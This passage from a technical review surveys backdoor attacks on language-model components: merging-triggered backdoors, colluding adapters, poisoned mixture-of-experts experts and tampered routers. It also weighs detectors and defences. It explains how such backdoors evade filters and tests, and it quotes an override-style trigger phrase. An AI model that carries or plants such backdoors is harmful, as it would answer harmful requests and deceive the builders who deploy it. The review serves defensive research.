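Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, reduced the number of trojaned components to one. Their attack, SMOKE, produces a model that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. When a builder merges it with ordinary models from the same base, the merged model answers harmful requests that contain the trigger. The attacker would advertise the original model as having especially good safety training, so a builder might add it to make a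 merge safer.

If each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, a border separates the models that refuse requests containing the trigger from the models that answer them. SMOKE places its model on the safe side but close to the border, and merging moves the weights across. Chen and colleagues prove that such positions exist, but the proof assumes that some merge moves the weights in the right direction. It doesn't show that one model can work with many unknown merge partners.

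During training, SMOKE simulates merges by adding small changes to the weights. It adjusts those changes to suppress the backdoor as strongly as possible, then trains the model to be harmful despite them. RogueMerge simulates merges in a similar way, but SMOKE also trains the model to behave well before merging.

The table shows the percentage of 120 harmful requests that each model failed to refuse. The ranges cover three merging methods.

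| | Alone, with trigger | Merged with one model, with trigger | Merged with two models, with trigger | Merged with two models, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 91–93 | 93–94 | 16–18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 86–88 | 88–89 | 3–4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0 | 95–96 | 93–95 | 0 |

Adding a second untampered model to the merge did not weaken the attack. The merged Llama model showed a small warning sign. Without the trigger, it failed to refuse at least 16% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for a merge of only untampered models. The merged Qwen model showed no such sign.

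*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image models in which the second component is the user's own customisation. In visual prompt learning, the user leaves a downloaded model unchanged and trains a border of pixels that goes around each picture and adapts the model to a new task. The attacker simulates this step while preparing the model, so that the trigger should work only after the user has added the trained border.

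Once customised, a widely used model called ResNet50 assigned 97% to 99% of images with the trigger to the attacker's class, depending on the dataset. Without customisation, the rate was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model and about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

However, the evidence that the backdoor is otherwise dormant is inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report that the backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 28% of ordinary test images but only 24.16% of the same images with the trigger added, which is exactly the clean model's error rate. Adding a trigger should not make a model more accurate, so they may have tested the clean model twice by mistake.

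The attacker also has to guess roughly what the user will do with the model. The attack worked 98% of the time when the attacker prepared it with similar pictures from another dataset. When the attacker prepared it with photographs of faces and the user wanted to classify animals and vehicles, the customised model was right only 11.5% of the time, so the user would probably have discarded it. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* adds that the user must match the old classes to the new ones as the attacker recommends.

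### Other attacks split into parts

The two matrices in a single LoRA adapter, A and B, can also each look normal while their product changes the model in a harmful way. Suppose honest values for an entry in either matrix lie between 1 and 3, and their product is normally about 4. An attacker who submits 3 and 3 stays within the range for each matrix but produces 9. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes an attack of this type on federated learning, where a coordinator checks and averages the participants' A and B matrices separately. Spreading small changes over many layers and rounds makes the attack even harder to notice.

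Promptfoo's *LoRA Unverified Product Poisoning* (2026) recommends checking the product of the adapter's two matrices. Federated systems often skip this check to save computation, but someone who downloads a finished adapter can easily do it, because the download includes both matrices and the model needs their product anyway. This attack is therefore much less of a problem on a hub than in federated learning.

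In conjunctive poisoning, the two parts are a configuration file and a wrapper, which is a script that formats prompts and processes a model's replies. The wrapper alters a reply only if a hidden marker in its own text matches values in the file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested the method with fifteen models without changing any of them, so a signature on the weights would remain valid. In their design, the check also needs a secret key that the attacker does not publish with the files. Someone has to put that key on the machine that runs the wrapper, which would be difficult for an outsider.

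As with the malicious chat templates described earlier, the model itself is not a trojaned component.

Aalto SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) uses "collusion" in a different sense. It summarises a systematic study of attackers who help one another. In a typical case, one attacker poisons a model's training data so that another can more easily learn whose records the data contains. Each attack can work without the other, whereas the Shakespeare and mathematics adapters are harmless until a user loads both.

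### How both parts end up in one model

An attacker who needs two components must persuade the same person to choose both. If a hub had 10,000 adapters for one base model and a user picked two at random, the chance of getting a particular pair would be 1 in 49,995,000. *Colluding LoRA* suggests that the attacker could present the adapters as a matching set or write descriptions that recommend using them together.

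That seems plausible for a writing-style adapter and a mathematics adapter, and more so for a set of tools aimed at one profession. But figures from the image-generation service mentioned earlier suggest that few people combine adapters.

The hub can also use a recommendation to identify which pair to test. An attacker can make the connection less obvious by uploading the adapters from two accounts and recommending the combination in a tutorial on another site. The attacker could also try to make both adapters popular enough that people combine them without a recommendation, but that takes much more effort than publishing one bad file.

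The TrojanMerge experiments used altered versions of well-known models. A builder who gets the originals from their publishers and checks the files' hashes would avoid the altered copies. To get builders to use those copies, an attacker would have to offer something the originals lack, such as better results in a particular field, but the alterations tend to reduce performance.

When companies pool their models, each normally contributes only one, so a two-part attack would need two dishonest partners or one who controls two contributions. Single-component attacks such as BadMerging and SMOKE do not have this requirement, so they are probably more practical for most attackers.

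### Testing every combination or only one

*Colluding LoRA* argues that hubs cannot protect users from such attacks by testing. A hub can check 10,000 adapters one at a time, but they form 49,995,000 pairs. At one minute per test, one machine would need about 95 years to test every pair. A thousand machines could do it in five weeks, but each new adapter would add 10,000 pairs, and there are about 167 billion possible sets of three. The hub would also have to guess which coefficients people use.

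The argument is correct for hubs, but it slightly overstates their difficulty. Almost nobody will ever use most of these pairs. A hub could test the 4,950 pairs formed by the hundred most popular adapters for a base model, plus any pairs that publishers recommend or users often load together. This would not catch every attack, but it would cover many of the combinations people use.

A deployer (whoever puts the assembled model into use) has a far easier task because they need to test only one combination. Testing it easily exposes composition-triggered attacks because the harmful behaviour appears in response to ordinary requests. If a merged model answers 72% of harmful requests, as the Llama 2 model did after TrojanMerge, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is about three in a million, assuming the answers are independent. With the colluding adapters on Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, one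 or two requests from AdvBench would usually be enough to reveal the attack.

The deployer has to test the same components and coefficients that the finished system uses, and repeat the test after every change. Services that let customers combine adapters freely have too many combinations to test, as the hub does, though on a smaller scale. Twenty adapters form 190 pairs and more than a million sets. Such a service could limit customers to the combinations it has tested. People who assemble models on their own computers may not test them at all.

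Testing only the finished model works less well if the attack also needs a secret trigger. The merged Qwen model with the SMOKE component refused every harmful request in the ordinary test but failed to refuse at least 93% of them when the trigger was present. The deployer has the right combination of components but does not know which input to try. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and a dictionary search would miss SMOKE's trigger because it consisted of three mostly invented words.

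In the document that accompanies their code, Wang and colleagues recommend checking the merged model as a defence against MergeBackdoor. This is still worthwhile, because merging activates a dormant backdoor and so gives a detector a chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues tested a detector called BEAT, which examines requests as they arrive and therefore doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. On merged models, it rated a harmful request with the trigger as more suspicious than one without it 94% to 100% of the time. On the separate SMOKE models, it did so only 50% to 57% of the time, little better than guessing.

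Because SMOKE works with different partners, a hub could also check 10,000 uploaded models by merging each with one trusted model and scanning the results, instead of testing all 49,995,000 pairs. The hub would still have to find a trigger it doesn't know. BEAT could not do that, because it recognises a trigger only when somebody sends one.

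## Poisoned experts in upcycled mixture-of-experts models

Upcycling keeps a poisoned expert's feed-forward layers intact, but the attack can still fail in two ways. Safe experts can outweigh the poisoned one when a layer blends their outputs. The router may also never select the poisoned expert for a harmful request, because someone other than the expert's supplier trains the router later, usually on ordinary examples of each expert's subject.

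A calculation with invented numbers shows how the obstacles combine. Suppose that, at the start of a reply to a harmful request, the poisoned expert pushes the model towards answering with a strength of 3, while the safe experts push it towards refusing with a strength of 2. If the poisoned expert has a weight of g and the safe experts share the rest, the net push towards answering is

3g − 2(1 − g) = 5g − 2

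The model answers if the poisoned expert's weight, g, is above 0.4. If the attacker doubles that expert's push to 6, g only needs to be above 0.25. But if g is 0, the strength of the push makes no difference.

MOEVIL, which Kim and colleagues presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2025, addresses both obstacles. The attacker knows that builders take feed-forward layers from fine-tuned models, but doesn't know how the router will work and has no access to the assembly process.

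### How MOEVIL attracts the router

The attacker starts with a model fine-tuned for the expert's advertised task, such as mathematics. To overcome dilution, the attacker then trains the model on pairs of replies to harmful requests, strengthening its tendency to give the harmful answer rather than refuse.

The method also exploits the router, whose only input is the vector that represents a token at a given layer. During assembly, the router learns which vectors are typical of mathematics, programming and the other subjects. Its training includes no harmful requests, so it routes them according to the subject they most resemble. The attacker therefore trains the expert so that its vectors at the start of a harmful answer point in nearly the same direction as its vectors in a mathematical solution.

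A router might score a token for mathematics by the first number in its vector and for programming by the second. Before the attack, the first token of a harmful answer might have the vector (0.3, 0.8), so the router would send it to the programming expert. If the attack changes the vector to (0.9, 0.3), the router sends the token to the poisoned mathematics expert instead.

MOEVIL concentrates on the first few tokens because they largely determine whether the whole reply is safe. A reply that begins by agreeing to help usually goes on to help, even if safe experts produce most of what follows. In the assembled Llama model, the poisoned expert's weight was much higher than normal for roughly the first ten tokens and closer to normal after that.

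The attacker only partly controls the router's input, because a token's vector in the assembled model also depends on the attention layers and on the outputs of other experts in earlier layers. This may explain why the attack affected some layers much more than others.

The router in the main tests chose two of four experts for each token. When the four weights add up to 1, an expert with a weight above 1/3 is always chosen, because if two others had at least as much weight, the three weights would add up to more than 1.

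Kim and colleagues found that the poisoned expert's weight exceeded 0.33 in 11 of the model's 28 layers, and they conclude that the router was certain to choose it there. But these weights are averages over the first four tokens of the harmful answers, so they show a strong preference for the poisoned expert in those layers, not a guarantee that the router chose it for every token. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.35, yet the router could skip the expert on the last two tokens.

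### How much harm one expert can do

Kim and colleagues combined four models of about 3 billion parameters each, specialising in mathematics, programming, commonsense reasoning and biomedical questions. They poisoned only the mathematics expert, then froze all the experts and trained the routers. The table gives harmfulness scores on AdvBench for the mathematics expert alone and for the mixture that contains it.

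| Training of the mathematics expert | Llama, alone | Llama, mixture | Qwen, alone | Qwen, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 2.50 |
| Harmful preference training only | 96.73 | 0.77 | 98.46 | 6.15 |
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 96.15 | 51.92 | 98.08 | 35.19 |
| MOEVIL | 96.54 | 79.42 | 98.27 | 64.04 |

The three poisoned Llama experts were almost equally harmful alone, but the safest of their mixtures was about as safe as one without a poisoned expert, while the least safe answered four in five harmful requests. A mixture can be safe even if it contains a very unsafe expert. Preference training produced an expert that complied with nearly every harmful request, yet it had almost no effect on the Llama mixture, apparently because the routers selected safe experts more often.

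Ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which requires no knowledge of routing, still produced a Llama mixture that answered half of the harmful requests, so Kim and colleagues go too far in describing the older methods as ineffective against mixtures. Its results varied widely, however. In mixtures of three Llama experts, it scored 63.85 when the other two specialised in programming and biomedicine, but 3.65 when they specialised in reasoning and biomedicine. MOEVIL scored between 69.42 and 82.69 in all three combinations tested.

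Tests of ordinary skills did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned Llama expert solved 80.1% of mathematics problems, compared with 80.8% for the unpoisoned one. The poisoned mixture kept 96.4% of the separate experts' performance in their own subjects, slightly more than the 95.7% kept by the unpoisoned mixture.

### Other routers, more experts and other subjects

Adding safe experts weakened the attack but did not make the model safe. With six Llama experts instead of four, MOEVIL's score fell from 79.42 to 54.62. Extra experts also take up memory, which limits how many a builder can add.

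Changing the router had less predictable effects. Training normally includes load balancing, which pushes the router toward using all the experts. The researchers also tried training without it, sampling a single expert for each token, and blending all four experts.

| Router | Llama, ordinary harmful fine-tuning | Llama, MOEVIL | Qwen, ordinary harmful fine-tuning | Qwen, MOEVIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
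| Two experts per token | 51.92 | 79.42 | 35.19 | 64.04 |
| Two experts, no load balancing | 38.27 | 65.00 | 44.04 | 56.54 |
| One sampled expert | 3.46 | 32.88 | 6.73 | 85.77 |
| All four experts | 17.12 | 64.04 | 27.31 | 76.92 |

Sampling one expert at a time does not dependably protect a model against MOEVIL. The attack scored low on Llama with this type of router, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the router spreading its choices almost evenly, limiting how often it picks the poisoned expert. But the same type of router gave MOEVIL its highest score on Qwen. When a router uses only one expert at a time, no other expert dilutes the poisoned expert's output on the tokens it receives.

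The attack's success also depends on which expert the attacker supplies. In the Llama mixture, the score reached 90.38 with a poisoned programming expert, but only 15.38 with a poisoned reasoning expert and 4.62 with a poisoned biomedical expert. The reasoning and biomedical experts had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, which is very different from writing a harmful explanation in full sentences. A biomedical expert trained to write explanations could be as useful to an attacker as the mathematics expert, so these results don't show that biomedical experts from untrusted sources are safe.

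The tests favour the attacker in one respect, because the researchers chose the attack's settings by experiment and a real attacker could not try them on the builder's mixture. An attacker could still test settings on a mixture made from public models, though, and MOEVIL scored above 50 across the settings that needed this kind of tuning. The experiments don't show whether the results hold for much larger experts, or for mixtures whose builders retrain everything after assembly.

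### Defences inside the mixture

A builder can use MOEVIL's method to make a defensive expert. Kim and colleagues trained the programming expert to prefer refusals and made the start of a refusal resemble its programming answers, so that the routers would favour this expert when the model refused. In the Llama mixture, this defence reduced the score for ordinary harmful fine-tuning from 51.92 to 0.58 and the score for MOEVIL from 79.42 to 29.81. The mixture's other skills hardly changed.

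This test favored the defender, who knew how the attack worked and trained on the same harmful requests as the attacker. The defender also chose the programming expert, which earlier tests had shown the routers selected most readily. The model still answered about three in ten harmful requests. A builder facing an unfamiliar attack would probably get a worse result.

Another option is to give the assembled model safety training. A version that takes less compute changes only the routers, so that they might learn to send harmful requests to safe experts. It worked well against one poisoned expert but largely failed against several, partly because there can be too few safe experts to choose from. If three of four experts are poisoned and the router must choose two, at least one of its choices is poisoned, however well it has been trained. With two poisoned experts, the router could in principle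 avoid both, so a shortage of safe experts alone would not make the defence fail.

Retraining the experts in four of the 28 layers as well made the model much safer, even with two or three poisoned experts. It required 3,512 times as many trainable weights, which Kim and colleagues present as a fundamental conflict between safety and efficiency. The ratio is so large partly because routers have very few weights. Retraining four layers of a small model still costs much less than retraining all of it, and the extra cost may well be acceptable for a public service.

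### A simple test exposes the expert

The main objection to MOEVIL as a practical threat is that its expert is not designed to look safe. When run alone, the Llama version answered 96.54% of harmful requests. If the answers are independent, it would refuse three in a row about four times in 100,000. None of the eight benign experts scored above 7.69, so the builder could distinguish the poisoned expert from them without a precise threshold.

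Testing the finished mixture with harmful requests would also expose the attack, as it does with TrojanMerge. MOEVIL therefore mainly threatens builders who test mathematics and programming but not harmful requests. The colluding adapters in the previous section are much harder to catch before assembly because each refuses harmful requests when loaded alone.

Kim and colleagues accept that vetting every expert could be a fundamental solution, but they argue that many public fine-tunes are unsafe without malicious intent, often because they come from base models with no safety training. Rejecting them all would deprive the builder of some of the best specialists, and retraining them all would be expensive.

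This reply is partly persuasive. A builder who knowingly accepts an unsafe mathematics expert might expect three safe experts to compensate, and they did in the Llama mixture with preference training alone. The builder can learn from testing the expert individually that it is unsafe, but not whether its publisher also trained it to attract routers. However, the builder can also test the finished mixture. If the mixture fails, an obvious first step is to remove the experts that failed individually.

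### Could a trigger hide the expert?

In principle, an expert could refuse harmful requests in every ordinary test and answer them only when a secret trigger appears. The tests just described would miss this, whether run on the expert alone or on the mixture. Kim and colleagues did not test a trigger, and nobody appears to have shown that a backdoor in a single supplied expert can control an upcycled mixture whose router somebody else trains later.

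Results from other kinds of assembly make such an attack plausible. SMOKE produces a model that behaves well on its own but has a working trigger after a merge. In LoRATK's tests, the feed-forward layers held most or all of the backdoor, and upcycling preserves those layers. MOEVIL itself shows that an expert can influence a router created later.

Combining these abilities would be harder than achieving any one of them. The trigger would have to both change the expert's behavior and make the router select that expert, which would still have to refuse when the trigger is absent. Builders also usually average the expert's attention layers with those of the other models, so the expert's layers would only partly determine how the model processes the trigger. How much of a backdoor would survive this averaging is an open question.

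As with routed adapters, a backdoor within the expert's own subject would avoid the routing problem. If a trigger made a programming expert write insecure code, the only obstacle would be dilution by other experts, and tests with harmful requests would probably not reveal the backdoor. This is an inference from how routing works, not an experimental result.

### Backdoors in a finished mixture

Several attacks put triggers into mixtures of experts, but in each one the attacker controls the whole model, and the victim downloads a finished mixture instead of assembling one.

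*BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes a public mixture-of-experts model and looks for experts that it rarely uses for a certain task. The attacker then searches for a short piece of text that makes the router choose those experts, and fine-tunes them to produce the intended output when this trigger appears. The attacker also changes the attention layers but leaves the router unchanged. Because ordinary inputs seldom reach the altered experts, the attack should do little damage to normal performance.

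Tests on three public mixture-of-experts models (Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE) covered text classification, inserting an insult and refusing ordinary requests. The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in 14 of 18 combinations of model and task. It was least successful on classifying emotions in tweets, where its success rate ranged from 61.6% on Mixtral to 92.6% on DeepSeek-MoE. Normal performance stayed close to that of models fine-tuned without the attack. On 2,464 inputs without the trigger, one model produced the insult once and the other two never did.

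A backdoor can achieve a high success rate without BADMOE's special use of experts. With the same fine-tuning, fixed phrases such as "Current year" often worked just as well. BADMOE's optimised trigger was more useful against ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text look unnatural. On Mixtral, ONION reduced the success rate of a conventional rare-phrase trigger from 97.5% to 36.5%, but BADMOE still succeeded 96% of the time.

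The attack depended on the altered experts. When Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced those experts' feed-forward weights with clean ones, the attack's success fell from at least 98% to 0 out of 200 in every model. Replacing the same number of other experts made no difference. Forcing ordinary inputs through the altered experts did not produce the insult, so the trigger does more than change which experts process the input.

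The researchers also tried to neutralise the backdoor without knowing the trigger. They either removed the experts that the model rarely used or rerouted those experts' tokens. The table shows attack success rates and the average quality of ordinary answers, which a language model rated from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Mixtral, attack success | Mixtral, answer quality | OLMoE, attack success | OLMoE, answer quality |
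|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.89 | 100% | 5.43 |
| Removing rarely used experts | 0% | 3.27 | 0% | 2.93 |
| Rerouting their tokens | 18% | 5.30 | 0.5% | 4.47 |

Removing experts did too much damage to be practical. Rerouting was a better compromise, especially on OLMoE, which has many more experts per layer to reroute to. Neither method suits a small upcycled mixture, where an expert that is unused on most requests may be the only one that can handle its subject.

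Comparing the model with a trusted original correctly located the two altered experts in Mixtral, but honest fine-tuning changed the weights by about the same amount. In an upcycled model, every expert has normally been fine-tuned, so locating the altered ones would be even less useful to the builder. The best warning sign was a change in the size of the experts' outputs, which flagged 55% of test prompts on the backdoored model and 1% on an honestly fine-tuned one.

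Someone who supplies only an expert cannot carry out most of BADMOE. The attacker fits the trigger to a router they can inspect, but an upcycled mixture's router doesn't exist when the supplier publishes the expert. Wang, Pang and colleagues do not claim that a trigger would transfer to a model with different routing, and they did not test merging. Kim and colleagues set BADMOE aside because its attacker needs access to the mixture's training.

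BADMOE is a realistic concern for people who download complete mixtures. Wang, Pang and colleagues support this by citing an earlier scan that flagged one public model on Hugging Face as likely backdoored, though this is a suspicion rather than a documented attack.

### Attacks that change the routing or retrain the mixture

BadSwitch requires the attacker to have even more control. In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a mixture-of-experts model on half-poisoned data and find the experts that respond most strongly to the trigger. They then retrain the model, restricting inputs with the trigger to these experts while ordinary inputs can still go to any expert. In one of their examples, the attacker is a company that runs a writing assistant and secretly sells favourable product reviews, so it controls the entire service.

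The attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on classification and 53% to 100% of the time on text generation. Its effect on ordinary accuracy was mixed. On a news classification test, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 91.5% in Google's Switch Transformer but fell from 88.9% to 75.0% in a Qwen mixture. In Switch Transformer, filtering the input with ONION lowered attack success by 5 to 26 percentage points, and further training on clean data lowered it by 7 to 16.

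These results may depend on special software. The method sends inputs that contain the trigger to the chosen experts, so something has to detect the trigger before the router selects experts. Wang, Pang and colleagues repeated the attack with ordinary routing, and its average success rate never exceeded 15.7%. On DeepSeek-MoE, which both teams tested, the attack's success rate on film-review classification was 100% in the original work and 9.3% in the repeat.

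A rival team adapted the attack for the replication, which is a reason for some caution, but the difference is too large to ignore. A person who supplies an expert cannot change the builder's routing software. If BadSwitch needs such a change, it is closer to the malicious wrappers described earlier than to a trojaned component.

Wang, Pang and colleagues describe BadPatches as an attack that exploits the routing in image models that divide a picture into patches and send each patch to experts. With visible triggers and 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.0%.

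Fine-pruning is a defence that first removes little-used parts of a network and then trains the rest on clean data. When the two steps were tested separately against BadPatches, pruning did not remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning the model for five passes through the data cut the attack's success rate to 2.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.4%.

That result is encouraging for builders who retrain the whole mixture after assembly. It doesn't help those who freeze the experts, because their training doesn't change the poisoned weights. Fine-tuning also doesn't always remove a backdoor. BADMOE still succeeded 92.5% of the time on Mixtral after three passes through 4,000 clean examples, although that training used a LoRA adapter and may have changed the model too little. The two attacks were tested with different models, triggers and training methods, so it is unclear which difference made BadPatches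 easier to remove.

### Tampering with the router

An attacker who controls the router may not need a poisoned expert. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* reports freezing every expert in OLMoE and retraining only the routers on poisoned data. The model then produced the target behaviour about 99.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and its accuracy on clean inputs did not fall. Blocking the expert that each layer's router favoured for triggered inputs sharply reduced the effect.

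Jiang, Huang and colleagues found in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* that some routes through a mixture-of-experts model turn safe outputs into harmful ones. Experts that behave well under the normal router can therefore become unsafe under a different one, which is another reason to test the complete model.

The attacker in *Trigger the Straggler* also changes only the router, but aims to slow the service down. Large mixtures spread their experts over several processors, and the trigger sends tokens to experts on a single processor, which becomes overloaded while the others wait. Limiting this effect to inputs with the trigger took extra care, because a router trained only on the triggered case sent every token to the chosen experts whether or not the trigger was present.

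An expert's supplier cannot use any of these router attacks if the builder trains the router independently. MOEVIL can only influence what that router learns. A person who downloads a ready-made FrankenMoE lacks this protection, and checking each expert's weights against the original model would not reveal a tampered router.

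## Detecting a backdoor in a single component

Testing a component with ordinary harmful requests won't reveal a backdoor that only a secret trigger activates, so a builder needs to look for other signs of tampering before using the component. Researchers have looked for them in the component's weights, in its reactions to likely trigger phrases and in the training examples it has memorised. Several detectors separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly or nearly perfectly. But the researchers made most of the poisoned models themselves, often with only one or two triggers, and some tests included very few clean models.

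### Statistics of an adapter's weights

An inspector who reads only the weights doesn't have to run the model or guess the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a backdoor is a simple rule, such as printing a certain word whenever the trigger appears, and should therefore leave a simple pattern in the adapter's update, ΔW.

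Any matrix is a sum of parts that each respond to one direction in the input and produce one direction in the output. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order, are the strengths of these parts. A rank-16 update has at most 16 of them. If a backdoor dominates the update, the first should be large compared with the rest, which two of the detector's statistics measure:

Concentration: E = σ₁ / Σⱼ σⱼ

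Entropy: H = −Σⱼ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σₖ σₖ

The detector also uses σ₁ itself, the update's Frobenius norm (its overall size, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the others. The table compares two invented updates, and its last column gives each statistic's AUC in the real tests. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter has a more suspicious value than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover three base models.

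| Statistic | Singular values 2 and 2 | Singular values 3 and 1 | AUC when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 2 | 3 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Overall size | 2.83 | 3.16 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Concentration | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Kurtosis | depends on the entries | depends on the entries | 0.79–0.98 |

The detector computes all five values for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then combines the 20 numbers into one score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each base model (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B) on 400 honest and 100 poisoned adapters. They tested each detector on another 50 honest and 50 poisoned adapters, and all three classified every adapter correctly.

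The test adapters were new, but the poisoned ones used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates as the adapters the detector was trained on. The benign test adapters also came from four of the same eight datasets. Fifty benign adapters are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of benign adapters would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 50.

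Lelle tested 19 summary statistics on the adapters described earlier, which filter out attempts to hijack a chatbot. Each adapter changes 196 matrices in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, seven in each of 28 layers. For every matrix, Lelle divided the size of the update by the square root of the number of entries:

n = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in × d_out)

Here d_in and d_out are the matrix's dimensions. The best statistic was the standard deviation of n across the 196 matrices, which rises when training enlarges some updates more than others. It separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the only four honest ones. In units of 10⁻⁴, the honest adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The gap between the groups is about a third as wide as the honest range, so a fifth honest adapter could easily have fallen in the poisoned range.

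It is also doubtful whether this statistic detects backdoors at all. Lelle trained three adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few to create a working backdoor, and all three scored above the range for honest adapters. Two of them scored higher than the average for adapters trained with 15 or 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors partly worked. The statistic may respond to contradictory training examples, whether or not the adapter learns a backdoor from them.

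The two studies disagree about which statistics are useful. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was the weakest signal, while Lelle's best statistics were all based on size. Lelle's most direct measures of concentration reached an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.64. The studies used different base models, attacks and sets of altered matrices, so there is no way to tell which difference explains the disagreement. Even within Lelle's experiments, the best statistic changed with the base model.

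| Base model | Honest adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, standard deviation of n | AUC, mean of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

In the larger Qwen model, the random seed affected the weights more than the poisoning did. The best of the 19 statistics flagged only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones. The perfect separation on Llama is weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate three adapters from three others one time in ten by chance, and Lelle tried many statistics.

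The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold that worked at rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's files, but would need clean adapters of the same rank for comparison.

The largest test is in *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The detector is trained directly on the adapters' weights rather than on a few chosen statistics. It was 99% accurate for adapters that classify text and 100% accurate for those that generate it. It also detected backdoors when the attack, adapter type or rank was absent from its training data. This is better evidence than either of the smaller studies provides, although the paper does not list new base models among the changes the detector can handle.

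PEFTGuard and the 20-number detector examine only the attention updates, so neither can detect a backdoor that is entirely in other layers. In the simplest form of LoRATK, the backdoor is in the feed-forward layers and the attention updates come unchanged from a clean adapter, so the 20 numbers would be identical to that adapter's. An inspector could include the feed-forward matrices, as Lelle does, but would have to retrain and retest the detector.

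### Trying likely trigger phrases

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter. It adds each of 21 phrases to the start of 60 known hijacking attempts and counts how many the filter then labels harmless. The phrases are the real trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical standards, five random rare phrases and five claims of authority.

The results are summarised by the average success rate over all the phrases and the gap between that average and the success rate of the best phrase. For an adapter with a weak backdoor, the best phrase worked 53% of the time and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. With a stronger backdoor that responded to several phrases, the average rose to about 30%.

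A real inspector wouldn't know the trigger, so Lelle repeated the test with shorter lists. The table shows how many of the 30 poisoned adapters Lelle detected using each number.

| Phrases in the list | Caught by the gap | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 | 30 |
| 20, without the exact trigger | 30 | 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 25 | 26 |

Removing the exact trigger made no difference because the other RFC citations also activated the backdoor. Without any RFC citations, the detector relied on the slight response to other standards, such as ISO, and missed some of the weakest backdoors.

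This dependence was much clearer with the longer trigger mentioned earlier, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Lelle used phrases unrelated to this trigger to test three adapters trained on it. Their gaps were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 percentage points, while the gap for an adapter without a backdoor was 2.9. The average worked slightly better, flagging two of the three backdoored adapters, with the third right at the threshold. An inspector could have tried dozens of reasonable phrases and found almost no sign of a backdoor.

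Overlap can also happen by chance. The list without RFC citations easily caught the Llama adapters because they had learned to respond to "per", the first word of the trigger, and nine phrases on the list began with those letters. An inspector cannot predict which part of an unknown trigger a model will learn.

This detector carries over to other models better than the weight statistics do. With thresholds set on the small Qwen model, it flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the larger Qwen model and all three on Llama, and it passed the one honest adapter tested on each. Its false-alarm rate remains uncertain. Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to pass the original four honest adapters, so the lack of false alarms among those four is not evidence that the rate is low. The threshold for the gap was 2.5 points, and a single message out of 60 changes the gap by 1.7. In the later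 tests with a longer list of phrases, one honest adapter had a gap of 3.1 points and would have been flagged.

The method also suits this task unusually well because a filter that sorts messages into two groups can make only one kind of dangerous mistake, so the inspector knows which mistake to count. An attacker could have given an adapter for general conversation any behaviour, and the inspector would need a separate test for each one they thought of.

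An inspector could search for triggers automatically instead of writing a list. Lelle tried a simple search that starts with random phrases and keeps changing words to make the filter more likely to answer "harmless". It separated three poisoned adapters from three honest ones. This result is promising, but the test was too small to show how well the search would find weak or unusual triggers.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

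Microsoft's scanner tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) summarises the three signatures it relies on.

The first is an unusual pattern in how the attention layers mix information between tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. This looks like two separate triangles on a chart of the attention weights. The trigger also makes the model's output much more predictable, because it is tied to a particular response.

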